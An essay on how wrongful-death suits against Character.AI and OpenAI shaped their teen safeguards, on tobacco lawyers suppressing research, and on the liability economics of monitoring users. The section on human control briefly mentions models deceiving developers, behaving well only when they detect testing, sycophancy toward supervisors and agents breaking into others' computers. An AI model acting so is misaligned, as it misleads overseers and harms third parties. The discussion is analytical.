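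## Which safety work AI labs have added after being sued

Families who blamed chatbots for their teenagers' deaths sued Character.AI in October 2024 and OpenAI in August 2025. Each company announced new safeguards the day it was sued. Safeguards take more than a day to design, so some of the work must have started earlier, and the timing of the announcements is weak evidence that the lawsuits prompted the safeguards.

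Character.AI, which runs an app for talking to invented characters, had about 70 employees in 2025 and is too small to count as a frontier lab. But its litigation has gone furthest, from a first suit through settlement to bankruptcy, and Google was a co-defendant. The main changes at the two companies came in this order:

| Date | Change | Recent suits | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI acts to block sexual conversations with minors | Garcia, the same day | Safety hiring already under way |
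| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families, days earlier | Press coverage |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Raine, August | Federal inquiry, Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 to handle users in distress | Raine, August | California chatbot law |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More families, September | California law, Senate bill, federal inquiry |
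| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | Seven further suits, November | California law takes effect |

### Character.AI from the first suit to bankruptcy

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of emotional and sexual conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced changes the day she sued to stop minors having sexual conversations with its characters. The company said it had been expanding its safety staff for six months, so the expansion began after Sewell's death but before the suit. Its managers may have expected a lawsuit or been catching up with the app's growth.

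Two Texas families sued in December, alleging that the chatbots had abused a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that updated safety features followed within days, and CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users* describes a different experience for teenagers. The company said it had spent the previous month developing a separate model for them. If so, the work began after Garcia's suit and before the Texas one. This timing is the clearest sign that a suit led to new work and not just an earlier announcement, although Garcia's case had also attracted a lot of press coverage by then.

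Character.AI went much further in October 2025, when it said it would stop under-18s having open-ended chats by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce age checks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025) calls this one of the most restrictive age policies on any chatbot platform. It affected about 10 per cent of the company's 20 million users, a large share to restrict just for good publicity.

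The company's own explanation, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025), mentions news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits. A defendant has a reason to leave lawsuits out, because crediting them might suggest that the old product was unsafe. But the other pressures were real. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, was questioning seven chatbot companies. California had just passed a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI and to suggest breaks to minors. The day before the announcement, two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. The California law required much less than Character.AI's own ban, but the Senate bill would have forced it to drop the same users.

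The lawsuits partly caused these pressures. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says several states began investigating the company after the 2024 wrongful-death suit. Garcia also testified to Congress on 16 September 2025, six weeks before the ban. She called the ban "too late" in NBC News' *Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide*. A suit can therefore change a company by informing officials as well as by threatening it with damages. If that happened here, the facts in Garcia's complaint mattered more than the amount she might win.

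Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban was a "good first step", but that the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages or what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost a chatbot they depended on emotionally. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports similar doubts. Jain also objected that the features that make users dependent remained for adults. The ban removed the users most likely to bring an expensive claim, which is closer to DuPont's withdrawal from implants than to making the product safer.

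In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The court dismissed hers and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability and that neither company had disclosed the terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the settlements require Character.AI to keep any of its safeguards.

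On 12 October 2026 Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

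Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures of $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for pay in the first eight months of 2026, a total of about $9.5 million a month. Character.AI's monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million, so at that rate of spending it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal fees. It had already stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind a chatbot, and adapted freely available ones instead. This cut capability work, but the company said the aim was to reduce operating costs, and lawsuits were only one reason it needed to save money.

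Lawsuits helped push Character.AI to protect children, but those safeguards may not survive the company's sale after it ran out of money. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them. By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing a plan to auction users' private chats, including children's, on 1 December (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors, and the states said the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

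### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". They asked for damages and for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

OpenAI published a description of its safeguards that day. It said it had planned to do so later, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis had persuaded it not to wait. It admitted that the safeguards could weaken during long conversations and promised parental controls. Some of the work was older than the suit. OpenAI said it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm. It also said that GPT-5, released on 7 August, gave poor answers in mental-health emergencies over 25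 per cent less often than GPT-4o, an earlier model.

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September, about five weeks after the Raines sued. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. In October, OpenAI said it had retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental-health experts, and that answers falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less common. These are the company's own measurements, and they do not separate the effect of the suit from that of the FTC inquiry, which began on 11 September.

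OpenAI had more varied reasons for adding age estimation. It announced the system on 16 September, the same day that Garcia and Adam's father testified to the Senate. The system was meant to infer from someone's use of ChatGPT whether they were under 18, and to apply stricter rules if so. OpenAI also had a commercial motive. In October 2025 it said it would allow adults to have erotic conversations, which would be hard to do without a way to tell adults from children. Age estimation is therefore both safety work and capability work, because it protects teenagers and helps OpenAI sell more to adults.

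Meta also announced parental controls for AI characters in autumn 2025, though it had not faced a prominent suit like the Raines' over a teenager's death linked to its chatbot. The pressure on it came largely from a Reuters report about internal guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The comparison is imperfect because Meta was also defending many suits over social media. Still, press coverage and regulators can apparently lead a company to add this kind of safeguard without a prominent wrongful-death suit against it.

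More families have sued OpenAI since it made these changes. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted over 20 pending cases in June 2026, and there were more than 50 by December. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring that suit, alleges that the safeguards are still insufficient. The growing number of cases doesn't show that they are, because people often sue long after an injury and the group's claims in the coordinated California proceeding focus on the design of GPT-4o.

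### User protection, misuse and human control

All the changes in the table protect users. Labs also do safety work to prevent misuse, such as blocking help with weapons, and to keep models under human control, such as testing whether a model will deceive its developers. Some lawsuits now concern misuse. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings, and the Tumbler Ridge suits concern violence by a user. No comparable change in work on human control has clearly followed a lawsuit.

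One explanation is that private claimants can sue only after an injury. The Garcia and Raine families could each identify a victim, a product and the safeguards they thought were missing. A model that might resist its developers in the future has not yet injured anyone, so no family can sue over it, and a manager trying to reduce next year's legal bills has little reason to fund research on it. Even under Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses, someone must first have suffered a smaller injury.

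Lawsuits can encourage work on human control as well as user protection. The states could raise the danger of rogue agents without waiting for someone to be injured. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If Iowa's count over the testing of agents succeeded, OpenAI could reduce its future liability through work on human control, by isolating its test systems better and monitoring its agents more closely.

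The Iowa count was less than two months old in December 2026, and it is one count in one of nine state suits. It also depends on a kind of failure that has already become visible, since an agent that breaks into someone else's computer leaves a victim and a record of what happened. There is no victim or record when a model behaves well only because it can tell that its developers are testing it. So suits like Iowa's may push labs to contain the agents they have now but do little for research on failures that would be hard to detect or might happen only once.

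Some work on user protection may also help with control, though age checks and alerts to parents do not. A model that drifts from its rules after hundreds of messages is dangerous both for a distressed teenager and for a company that leaves an agent running for days. The states also complain about sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with people. Alignment researchers worry about it because a model trained to please may tell its supervisors what they want to hear. OpenAI already knew about the problem when the Raines filed their wrongful-death suit, because it had withdrawn an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o four months earlier, in April 2025, after users complained.

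A list of new features shows little about how much a company spends on safety. A better measure would be the number of staff and amount of computing a lab assigned to each kind of safety work before and after a suit. The figures reported from Character.AI's bankruptcy come closest, but they give only totals for pay and for computing, with no separate amount for safety. Other evidence is weaker. Character.AI hired Karandeep Anand as chief executive in 2025 partly to improve its reputation on safety, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), though he left for Disney a month before the bankruptcy. The states suing OpenAI say it never fulfilled a pledge of computing power for safety research.

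Independent ratings are another rough measure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers. In both July 2025, before the Raine suit, and December 2025, after it, no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. This is consistent with the idea that injury suits do little to improve human control of AI. But three months is a short time for an effect to appear, and the panel relies heavily on what companies choose to publish.

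Lawsuits could also weaken work on keeping AI under human control. A lab sued over a chatbot might build new safeguards by reassigning people from long-term control research, which would shrink that research without an announced cut. This is plausible because the two kinds of work need similar skills, but there is no direct evidence that it has happened.

### What other organisations do after a lawsuit

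Safeguards that a company adds under legal pressure may not last once the pressure is gone. *The Mitigation of Reputational Risk via Responsive CSR* (Choi, Cook and colleagues, 2021) studied how listed US companies respond to class actions by their investors. It used 14,344 annual observations from 2001 to 2013 and a score that subtracts a company's weaknesses from its strengths on community, diversity, the environment and human rights.

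Sued companies scored 0.114 points higher the following year. That is 53 per cent of the average score, which was only 0.214, and amounts to one extra good point for about one sued company in nine. In a smaller sample of companies whose scores had risen, positive announcements clustered around the time the bad news came out, then increased again about three months after the suit. Scores stayed high while the case was pending and fell significantly around the time it settled.

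The improvement came from diversity and from community work such as charitable giving. Scores on the environment did not improve, and the companies' bad points also increased. Choi and colleagues left products out of their main score but mention that sued companies tended to do worse on them. Sued companies also advertised more. They seem to have been repairing their reputations more than reducing harm.

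Companies that get sued differ from those that don't, so the researchers also compared similar companies and used a 1999 court ruling that made investor suits harder to bring in California and other western states. Over the next two or three years, companies there had fewer good points and more bad ones than companies elsewhere, which suggests that the threat of suits had been improving companies' scores. Scores rose and fell around a suit in politically liberal states but not in conservative ones. Most frontier labs are based in California, one of the liberal states, where the effect was stronger.

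One worry is that AI labs will weaken their safeguards after the injury suits settle. Character.AI's limits on minors were still in place in October 2026, nine months after its settlements, but this is only mildly reassuring because state investigations of the company were still pending. A lab also has a stronger reason to keep a safeguard than to keep giving to charity. If it removed the safeguard and then injured another teenager, it would risk punitive damages because it could not claim to have been unaware of the danger. Most of OpenAI's cases are unresolved, so it is too early to know whether it will keep its safeguards after they end.

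Ownership may also affect how organizations respond to liability. *Profits, Reputation, and the Risk of Medical Malpractice Liability* (Cho and Zhou, 2021) compares non-profit and for-profit hospitals in the United States from 1997 to 2006, when malpractice awards varied and several states changed their liability laws. Non-profit hospitals adjusted their spending on care more than for-profit hospitals did when liability risk changed, especially if they had a good reputation for quality. Cho and Zhou reason that non-profits depend less on profits and more on support from donors and local communities, who cannot observe quality directly. An earlier version, *Response to the Risk of Service Liability*, attributes part of the difference to non-profits' greater sensitivity to reputational damage.

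Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean better care, since doctors who fear a lawsuit may order tests that patients don't need. And if non-profits respond more strongly to changes in risk, they should cut spending more when the law becomes more lenient, as well as raise it more when the law becomes stricter. A mission would then make an organisation more sensitive to liability without making it more careful when liability is low.

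Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main operating company, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Unlike a non-profit hospital, such a company can pay its profits to shareholders, and both labs need investors' money. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, but OpenAI still needs revenue. The hospital study is therefore weak evidence that the labs' charters will make them behave like non-profits.

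The reputational part of the argument probably applies better to AI labs. Choi and colleagues found larger responses among companies with more bad news about their social and environmental record, and critics can hold a lab to its promise to benefit humanity. A lab may respond quickly to a suit over a teenager's death because the public understands the accusation. It would get much less public credit for an advance in detecting deceptive models, because few outsiders could evaluate it. Anthropic would be the most interesting test because it has built much of its reputation on safety, but the large claims against it so far have been over books and songs.

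## How tobacco companies let lawyers control research

A company usually has to study a product before it can make it safer. The research may reveal a danger in time to fix it, but plaintiffs may also use it years later to prove in court that the company knew of the danger. Liability gives managers one reason to look for dangers and another to avoid finding them. Economists have worked out when each reason should outweigh the other. Internal papers from American tobacco companies are the fullest record of managers and lawyers acting on the reason to avoid finding dangers.

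### When a company gains from not testing

The theory starts with good news. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability gives people enough reason to learn how dangerous their activities are. Under strict liability it does, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. A company that has not tested its product has to choose precautions for an average danger. After a test, it can spend little if the product is safe and more if it is dangerous. If s is the chance that the product is safe, the test saves

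C(average) − [s × C(safe) + (1 − s) × C(dangerous)]

Each C is the lowest total of spending on precautions, x, and expected damages, p(x)h, that the company can achieve with what it knows. A test produces a positive saving whenever its result would change the company's precautions. If the company pays for all the harm, its saving equals the public's saving, so it runs every test worth running.

A negligence rule can lead companies to do the right amount of testing if courts expect them to have investigated the risk properly. Other versions of the rule can lead to too much testing or too little.

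Companies rarely pay for all the harm their products cause, because victims often can't prove what injured them. Suppose a company has sold a product for years, and the product has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, past sales have caused $400 million of harm and future sales will cause another $400 million. A $5 million test would reveal the danger, and a $20 million redesign would then prevent all the future harm. Without a test, victims could prove only a quarter of their losses. If they obtained a bad test result through discovery, they could recover $300 million for the past sales instead of $100 million.

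| Situation | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all harm | $160 million | $89 million |
| Claims hard to prove, result stays private | $40 million | $29 million |
| Claims hard to prove, plaintiffs obtain the result | $40 million | $69 million |

In the last row, the company refuses a $5 million test that would spare the public $80 million of expected harm. It refuses because the test would lower what it owes for future sales but raise what it owes for past sales by more. A company with no past sales would run the test even if plaintiffs could read the result, since its expected cost would fall from $20 million to $9 million. The incentive to avoid such tests should therefore be greatest for a company that has sold the same product for decades.

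Insurance can add to that temptation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may prefer to buy insurance before it learns its own risk, at a premium based on the average risk, because a bad test result would raise its costs.

Customers may also react to bad news. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule that makes companies publish what they learn with one that lets them choose. Suppose a company earns $100 million if customers assume its product carries an average risk, $130 million if it publishes a good test result and $80 million if it publishes a bad one. If the two results are equally likely and the company has to publish, testing raises its average earnings by only $5 million.

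If publication is voluntary, the company publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers become suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't assume the worst because some of these companies never ran a test. A silent company therefore earns perhaps $95 million. Testing now brings in $112.5 million on average, $17.5 million more than not testing. The company would run a $10 million test only if it were free to hide the result.

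Either compulsory or voluntary publication can be better for the public. Compulsory publication warns customers about every danger the company has found, but it also leads the company to look for fewer dangers. Polinsky and Shavell reached the same conclusion for negligence, where a careful company's customers bear the harm themselves. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, because customers who expect full compensation don't mind the risk, but smokers in the 1980s could not have expected full compensation.

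A company can also hide dangers by settling lawsuits on condition that the plaintiff stays silent. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, modelled a company that learns from its first customers' injuries how safe its product is, then decides whether to replace the technology behind it. It does so if the chance of injury exceeds the average for a new technology by more than

t / (N × L)

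Here t is the cost of replacement, N is the number of customers, and L is the total loss from each injury, including the legal costs of settling. Secret settlements stop plaintiffs from sharing evidence, so fewer of them have a case the company must settle. This lowers L and makes the company more tolerant of danger.

For example, suppose each injury causes $10,000 of harm and each settlement costs the two sides another $10,000 in legal expenses. The company has 100,000 customers. Replacing its technology costs $36 million, and the new technology injures 5 per cent of customers on average. If 80 per cent of injured customers can prove their case, the company replaces any technology that injures more than 7 per cent of customers. If secrecy cuts that share to 20 per cent, the company replaces only technologies that injure more than 8 per cent.

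In this model, secrecy makes customers wary, so they buy less of even the safest products. Daughety and Reinganum found that a company might therefore pay an outside auditor to confirm that it hides nothing, provided the audit is cheap and secrecy does little to weaken plaintiffs' cases. Tobacco companies did not meet the second condition, because secrecy greatly weakened the cases against them.

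### The lawyers at Brown & Williamson

Brown & Williamson, owned by the British group BAT, was the third-largest American cigarette maker. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at one of its law firms, helped sort the company's files by how much damage each could do in a lawsuit, and smuggled out thousands of pages. In May 1994, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of them from a sender who used the name "Mr. Butts", according to University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers*.

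The memos below come mainly from the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as ‘Deadwood’* (1994). Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* gives the date of the first memo, and Frontline's *Act III, Scene 1* quotes the memos from June 1984 and February 1986.

| Date | Author | Point |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 1963 | Addison Yeaman, general counsel | The company sells "an addictive drug", and research will probably connect smoke with cancer |
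| 1970 | David Hardy, outside lawyer | Company papers that seem to admit smoking causes disease would probably be "fatal to the defense" |
| 1979, two memos | J. Kendrick Wells, corporate counsel | Incoming research reports should pass through the law department |
| 12 June 1984 | Wells | Lawyers should take part in all BAT's work on smoking and health "from conception" |
| 17 January 1985 | Wells | The research department should box up "deadwood" reports and make no list of them |
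| 17 February 1986 | Wells | A study of how smoke particles stay in the airways could give plaintiffs useful data |

Hardy worried about BAT's scientists, who wrote more bluntly than the American company's lawyers liked. He pointed to the minutes of a 1969 research conference in Germany that mentioned lung cancer, emphysema and bronchitis as possible effects of smoke. He thought a jury would discount what "known enemies" of smoking said but believe the company's own employees.

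Wells' 1979 plan relied on the work-product doctrine, which usually lets a company withhold documents prepared for litigation. If the reports went to the law department, Brown & Williamson could claim that scientists had written them for its lawyers. The doctrine is closely related to attorney-client privilege, which lets people withhold confidential communications seeking or giving legal advice.

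The "deadwood" in the 1985 memo included reports from Janus, a secret programme of biological research that BAT ran in Germany from 1965 to 1978. Among other things, its scientists confirmed that tobacco tar caused tumours on mice. Wells had marked reports with an X and suggested storing them in the basement, possibly for later shipment to England. Frontline's *Act III, Scene 2* notes that nobody knows whether the company did this. When the memo became public, a company spokesman refused to discuss it, saying it was stolen and privileged. Wells declined to comment.

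Wells also tried to limit what Brown & Williamson learned. In another memo from February 1986, he wrote that he had asked the company's scientists to stop requesting status reports on all but the most vital research. For each project it wished to follow, the company would receive about half a page twice a year. This left less for a plaintiff to find, but it also gave the company's own scientists less to work from. It is the clearest sign in the papers that fear of lawsuits could lead a company to learn less, as well as to hide what it knew.

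*Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) analysed the leaked documents and found that lawyers also tried to control the words scientists used about smoking and health. A companion article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), concludes that lawyers helped choose which outside projects the industry funded, and that scientific merit played little part in the choice.

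Lawyers at other companies gave similar advice. A lawyer working for Philip Morris advised in 1983 that "performing and publishing" nicotine research seemed unwise, according to Taylor, in *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform*. Guardino and Daynard (2007), in *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”*, found that company lawyers told in-house scientists not to publish results that might be damaging. In an April 1984 newsletter, R.J. Reynolds warned employees about "myths" of memo writing, including the belief that a note marked "destroy after reading" was safe, according to Multinational Monitor's *Meet the Tobacco Papers*. A subpoena might arrive before the note was destroyed, the company explained, and the marking would lead the plaintiff's lawyer straight to it.

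The companies defended some of this as ordinary practice. Scott Appleton, a Brown & Williamson scientist who had worked for Reynolds, testified in a 1998 trial that he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising on research reports. In a Reynolds memo discussed at the same trial, Senkus wrote that the company "invalidated" about 15 reports a year for faults such as inaccuracies and pointless speculation, according to the Minnesota Daily. Any careful research department withdraws bad reports, but Senkus also suggested that scientists could rewrite passages that "appear objectionable", which could include accurate ones.

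The secrecy worked for a long time. The industry defeated about 150 lawsuits in the 1980s without paying anyone. About 50 of these lawsuits named Brown & Williamson. The *Los Angeles Times* reached the lawyers who had filed 49 of them, and none had obtained significant documents from the company before the case ended. When one plaintiff asked about its research into "the health consequences of cigarette smoking," the company objected that the phrase was unintelligible.

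Philip Morris, Lorillard and Liggett had to surrender papers in one case, brought by the family of Rose Cipollone. In 1988 a jury awarded the family $400,000 against Liggett, but an appeal court reversed the award.

### Liggett's palladium cigarette

Liggett & Myers, which made Chesterfield cigarettes, spent more than twenty years on research that led to a possibly safer cigarette, but never sold it. The main account is *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997), which Democratic minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight wrote after obtaining some of Liggett's privileged papers.

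In 1953, researchers outside the industry showed that painting condensed cigarette smoke on the skin of mice caused tumours. The next year, Liggett hired the research firm Arthur D. Little to help find the responsible substance and remove it. They traced most of the effect to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of chemicals that form when tobacco burns. After trying several hundred additives, they found that palladium was the best at stopping these chemicals from forming. Nitrates reduced them further, and a filter removed the extra nitrogen oxide that the nitrates produced.

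In mouse tests, condensate from the treated tobacco caused up to 100 per cent fewer cancerous tumours and up to 88 per cent fewer non-cancerous ones than condensate from untreated cigarettes. Almost no palladium passed through the filter. Liggett had spent $13 million on this biological testing by the end of 1978. In an undated memo, its lawyers wrote that it seemed clear "some major health benefits can be predicted".

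In a draft memo to another company lawyer, Robert Hooker, dated 18 October 1977, Liggett's general counsel, Joseph Greer, warned that advertising these results might set off cancer lawsuits that could "result in infinite liability".

Liggett had argued in two recent cases that mouse-painting tests were scientifically invalid. Greer reasoned that if the company now relied on such a test to show that the new cigarette caused 80 per cent fewer tumours than its regular Chesterfield blend, it would have "obliterated its defense". Greer also thought the launch might reveal that Liggett knew more about cancer than it had admitted. Liggett might then have to put a stronger warning on its existing brands, or face a finding of negligence for not having done so. The Federal Trade Commission would ask for proof of any health claim, and plaintiffs could use that proof.

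Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that a company will always publish good news. But Liggett's good news, that its new cigarette was safer, also suggested that the cigarettes it had been selling for decades were dangerous. Galasso and Luo's model, in which liability for an old product encourages a safer replacement, also leaves out the risk that launching the replacement will help people sue over the old one.

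A more innocent explanation is that Liggett believed what it argued in court, that results from animals do not apply directly to people. If so, its managers had no proof that palladium would protect smokers and could not honestly have advertised that it would. They had some grounds for doubt, since fewer tumours on a mouse's skin might mean little for heart disease or emphysema. But it is hard to see why a company that thought mouse tests were worthless would have spent $13 million on them, and Liggett's lawyers privately expected the benefits to be large.

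The committee's staff wrote only that the lawyers' advice "apparently" prevailed. Greer's memo is a draft, and the managers who made the decision may have had other reasons, such as the difficulty of satisfying the Federal Trade Commission or the effect on sales of the company's other brands. Still, for years Liggett's lawyers had been influencing what the company said and studied.

In September 1963 the lawyer Fred Haas objected to a letter telling doctors about the filter in Liggett's Lark cigarettes. He feared the letter implied that the results of animal experiments applied to people, and that this could "knock the props from under us" in court. By February 1971 he was general counsel, and he recommended funding a cancer study at Washington University partly because he didn't see how it could "ricochet to our detriment". The study did not involve smoking or look for the causes of cancer.

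### How lawsuits forced the papers into the open

Lawsuits made tobacco companies secretive, but they also exposed much of what the companies hid. Attorney-client privilege does not protect a scientific report just because someone has sent it to a lawyer. Under the crime-fraud exception, it also does not apply when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. A company that uses its lawyers to hide research therefore risks losing privilege over their advice as well as the research.

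An early attempt to use the exception failed. In *Haines v. Liggett Group*, a federal judge who had reviewed 1,500 of the industry's documents concluded in 1992 that the companies had abused the privilege to further a fraud. An appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. The plaintiff's lawyers, who had already spent millions of dollars, dropped the case because they could not afford to continue.

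A state could afford to contest the tobacco companies' claims of privilege. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield sued the major cigarette companies in August 1994. The companies claimed privilege over more than 150,000 documents, and the court ordered them to submit them all for review. The state eventually defeated the claims for millions of pages. Congress was also demanding the papers, and the companies put them online. In April 1998 a House committee posted another 39,000 documents.

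Two settlements that year, Minnesota's and the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required payments to 46 other states, made most of the companies keep their documents on public websites until June 2010. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* puts the total at about 40 million pages. The release was incomplete. According to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents*, the collections of six companies still include entries for documents withheld as privileged.

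In a paper for the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, McDermott argues that the campaign to obtain these documents damaged legitimate privilege, and objects that the first of them became public through theft. A manager who expects a court to read everything may stop asking lawyers whether a product is safe enough, which could make the company less careful. But Brown & Williamson's lawyers were not giving that kind of advice when they marked scientific reports for removal from the research department.

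### How much of the secrecy liability caused

Tobacco companies would have had reason to keep quiet even if nobody could sue them. At a BAT research conference in 1962, the scientist James Green suggested accepting that smoking caused lung cancer. Anthony McCormick, a director, replied that this would be irresponsible, because the company had to consider its business and the people who depended on it, including employees, retailers and tobacco farmers. He didn't mention lawsuits in the reported remarks. An admission would have reduced sales, and commercial motives alone could explain the industry's public denials.

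Commercial motives explain the companies' internal behaviour less well. BAT and Brown & Williamson sold the same kind of product and belonged to the same group, so they had similar commercial reasons for silence. Yet BAT's scientists wrote openly to each other about cancer, while lawyers at the American subsidiary tried to control where their reports were sent, shorten them and remove them. The obvious difference is that the subsidiary was facing lawsuits in American courts. Concern about customers alone would not give a company a reason to claim that a scientist wrote a report for its lawyers.

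This comparison covers only one corporate group, but there is no better one, because there was hardly a time when the industry had strong evidence of harm but no lawsuits to fear. The mouse experiments appeared in 1953, and the first lawsuits against several of the major companies began in March 1954. The surviving papers also overstate the role of lawyers, because many survive as a result of preparations for litigation, and a lawyer's memo naturally gives legal reasons.

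The lawyers worried about government action as well as damages. Wells wrote in 1985 that large awards might lead Congress to create a compensation fund that would take a large share of cigarette makers' profits. A Reynolds employee warned colleagues that if they studied whether smokers believed the health warning on packets, regulators might use the results to demand a new one. Limiting private lawsuits would not have removed this fear of regulators as a reason to avoid research.

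Some writers infer from the lawyers' caution that the companies already knew smoking was harmful. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) argues that a company unconvinced of the harm would not have feared new research. That goes a little too far, since a defendant can also fear a misleading result. But Yeaman's 1963 memo shows that Brown & Williamson's top lawyer expected the evidence to get worse, and in that position each new study was more likely to hurt the company than help it.

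Tobacco is also an extreme case because cigarette makers had no cheap way to make their product safe. In the earlier example, a $20 million redesign removed the danger, so even a company with a guilty past could gain from testing. A cigarette maker that learned its product caused cancer could do little except sell less.

Liggett may have been the exception, which makes its decision not to launch its cigarette the best evidence that liability itself did harm. A company would normally have a commercial reason to launch a cigarette it could advertise as safer, and Liggett had already paid for the research. Greer objected almost entirely because of what the launch would prove in court.

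## What AI labs record, publish and promise when they expect lawsuits

Plaintiffs can use an AI lab's monitoring, research and safety promises against it, as they used the tobacco companies' research. The evidence about labs comes from complaints, court rulings and company announcements, which show more about what labs did than why. Nobody has leaked a lab's legal files the way Merrell Williams leaked Brown & Williamson's.

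### Tumbler Ridge and the cost of knowing

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the account's 18-year-old owner killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

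The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police. The company's leaders debated this internally and decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Dupré summarises.

The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They say the public relations team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations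 played any part.

Both sides agree that OpenAI had noticed the account, and that alone helps the plaintiffs. If OpenAI had never scanned conversations for violence, the plaintiffs would have to prove that it should have. Their law firm, Edelson PC, made a similar allegation for Adam Raine's family. The firm says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that OpenAI's monitoring had repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

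Suppose ten of a lab's users will each carry out a violent attack this year. Monitoring costs $20 million and identifies six of them in time, and the police can stop three of those six if the lab reports them. On average, an attack costs the lab $5 million if it knew nothing, $1 million if it had warned the police, and $30 million if it knew and didn't report the user.

| What the lab does | Attacks | Cost to the lab |
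|---|---|---|
| Does not monitor | 10 | $50 million |
| Monitors and reports all six | 7 | $43 million |
| Monitors and reports nobody | 10 | $220 million |

Liability strongly discourages the lab from monitoring users without reporting the dangers it finds, but it only slightly favours monitoring and reporting over not monitoring at all. If the lab also reported innocent people by mistake, and their complaints cost it $10 million, not monitoring would be the cheapest policy. Courts could change this by holding labs responsible for dangers they should have found. If a lab that refused to monitor had to pay $8 million per attack, ten attacks would cost it $80 million.

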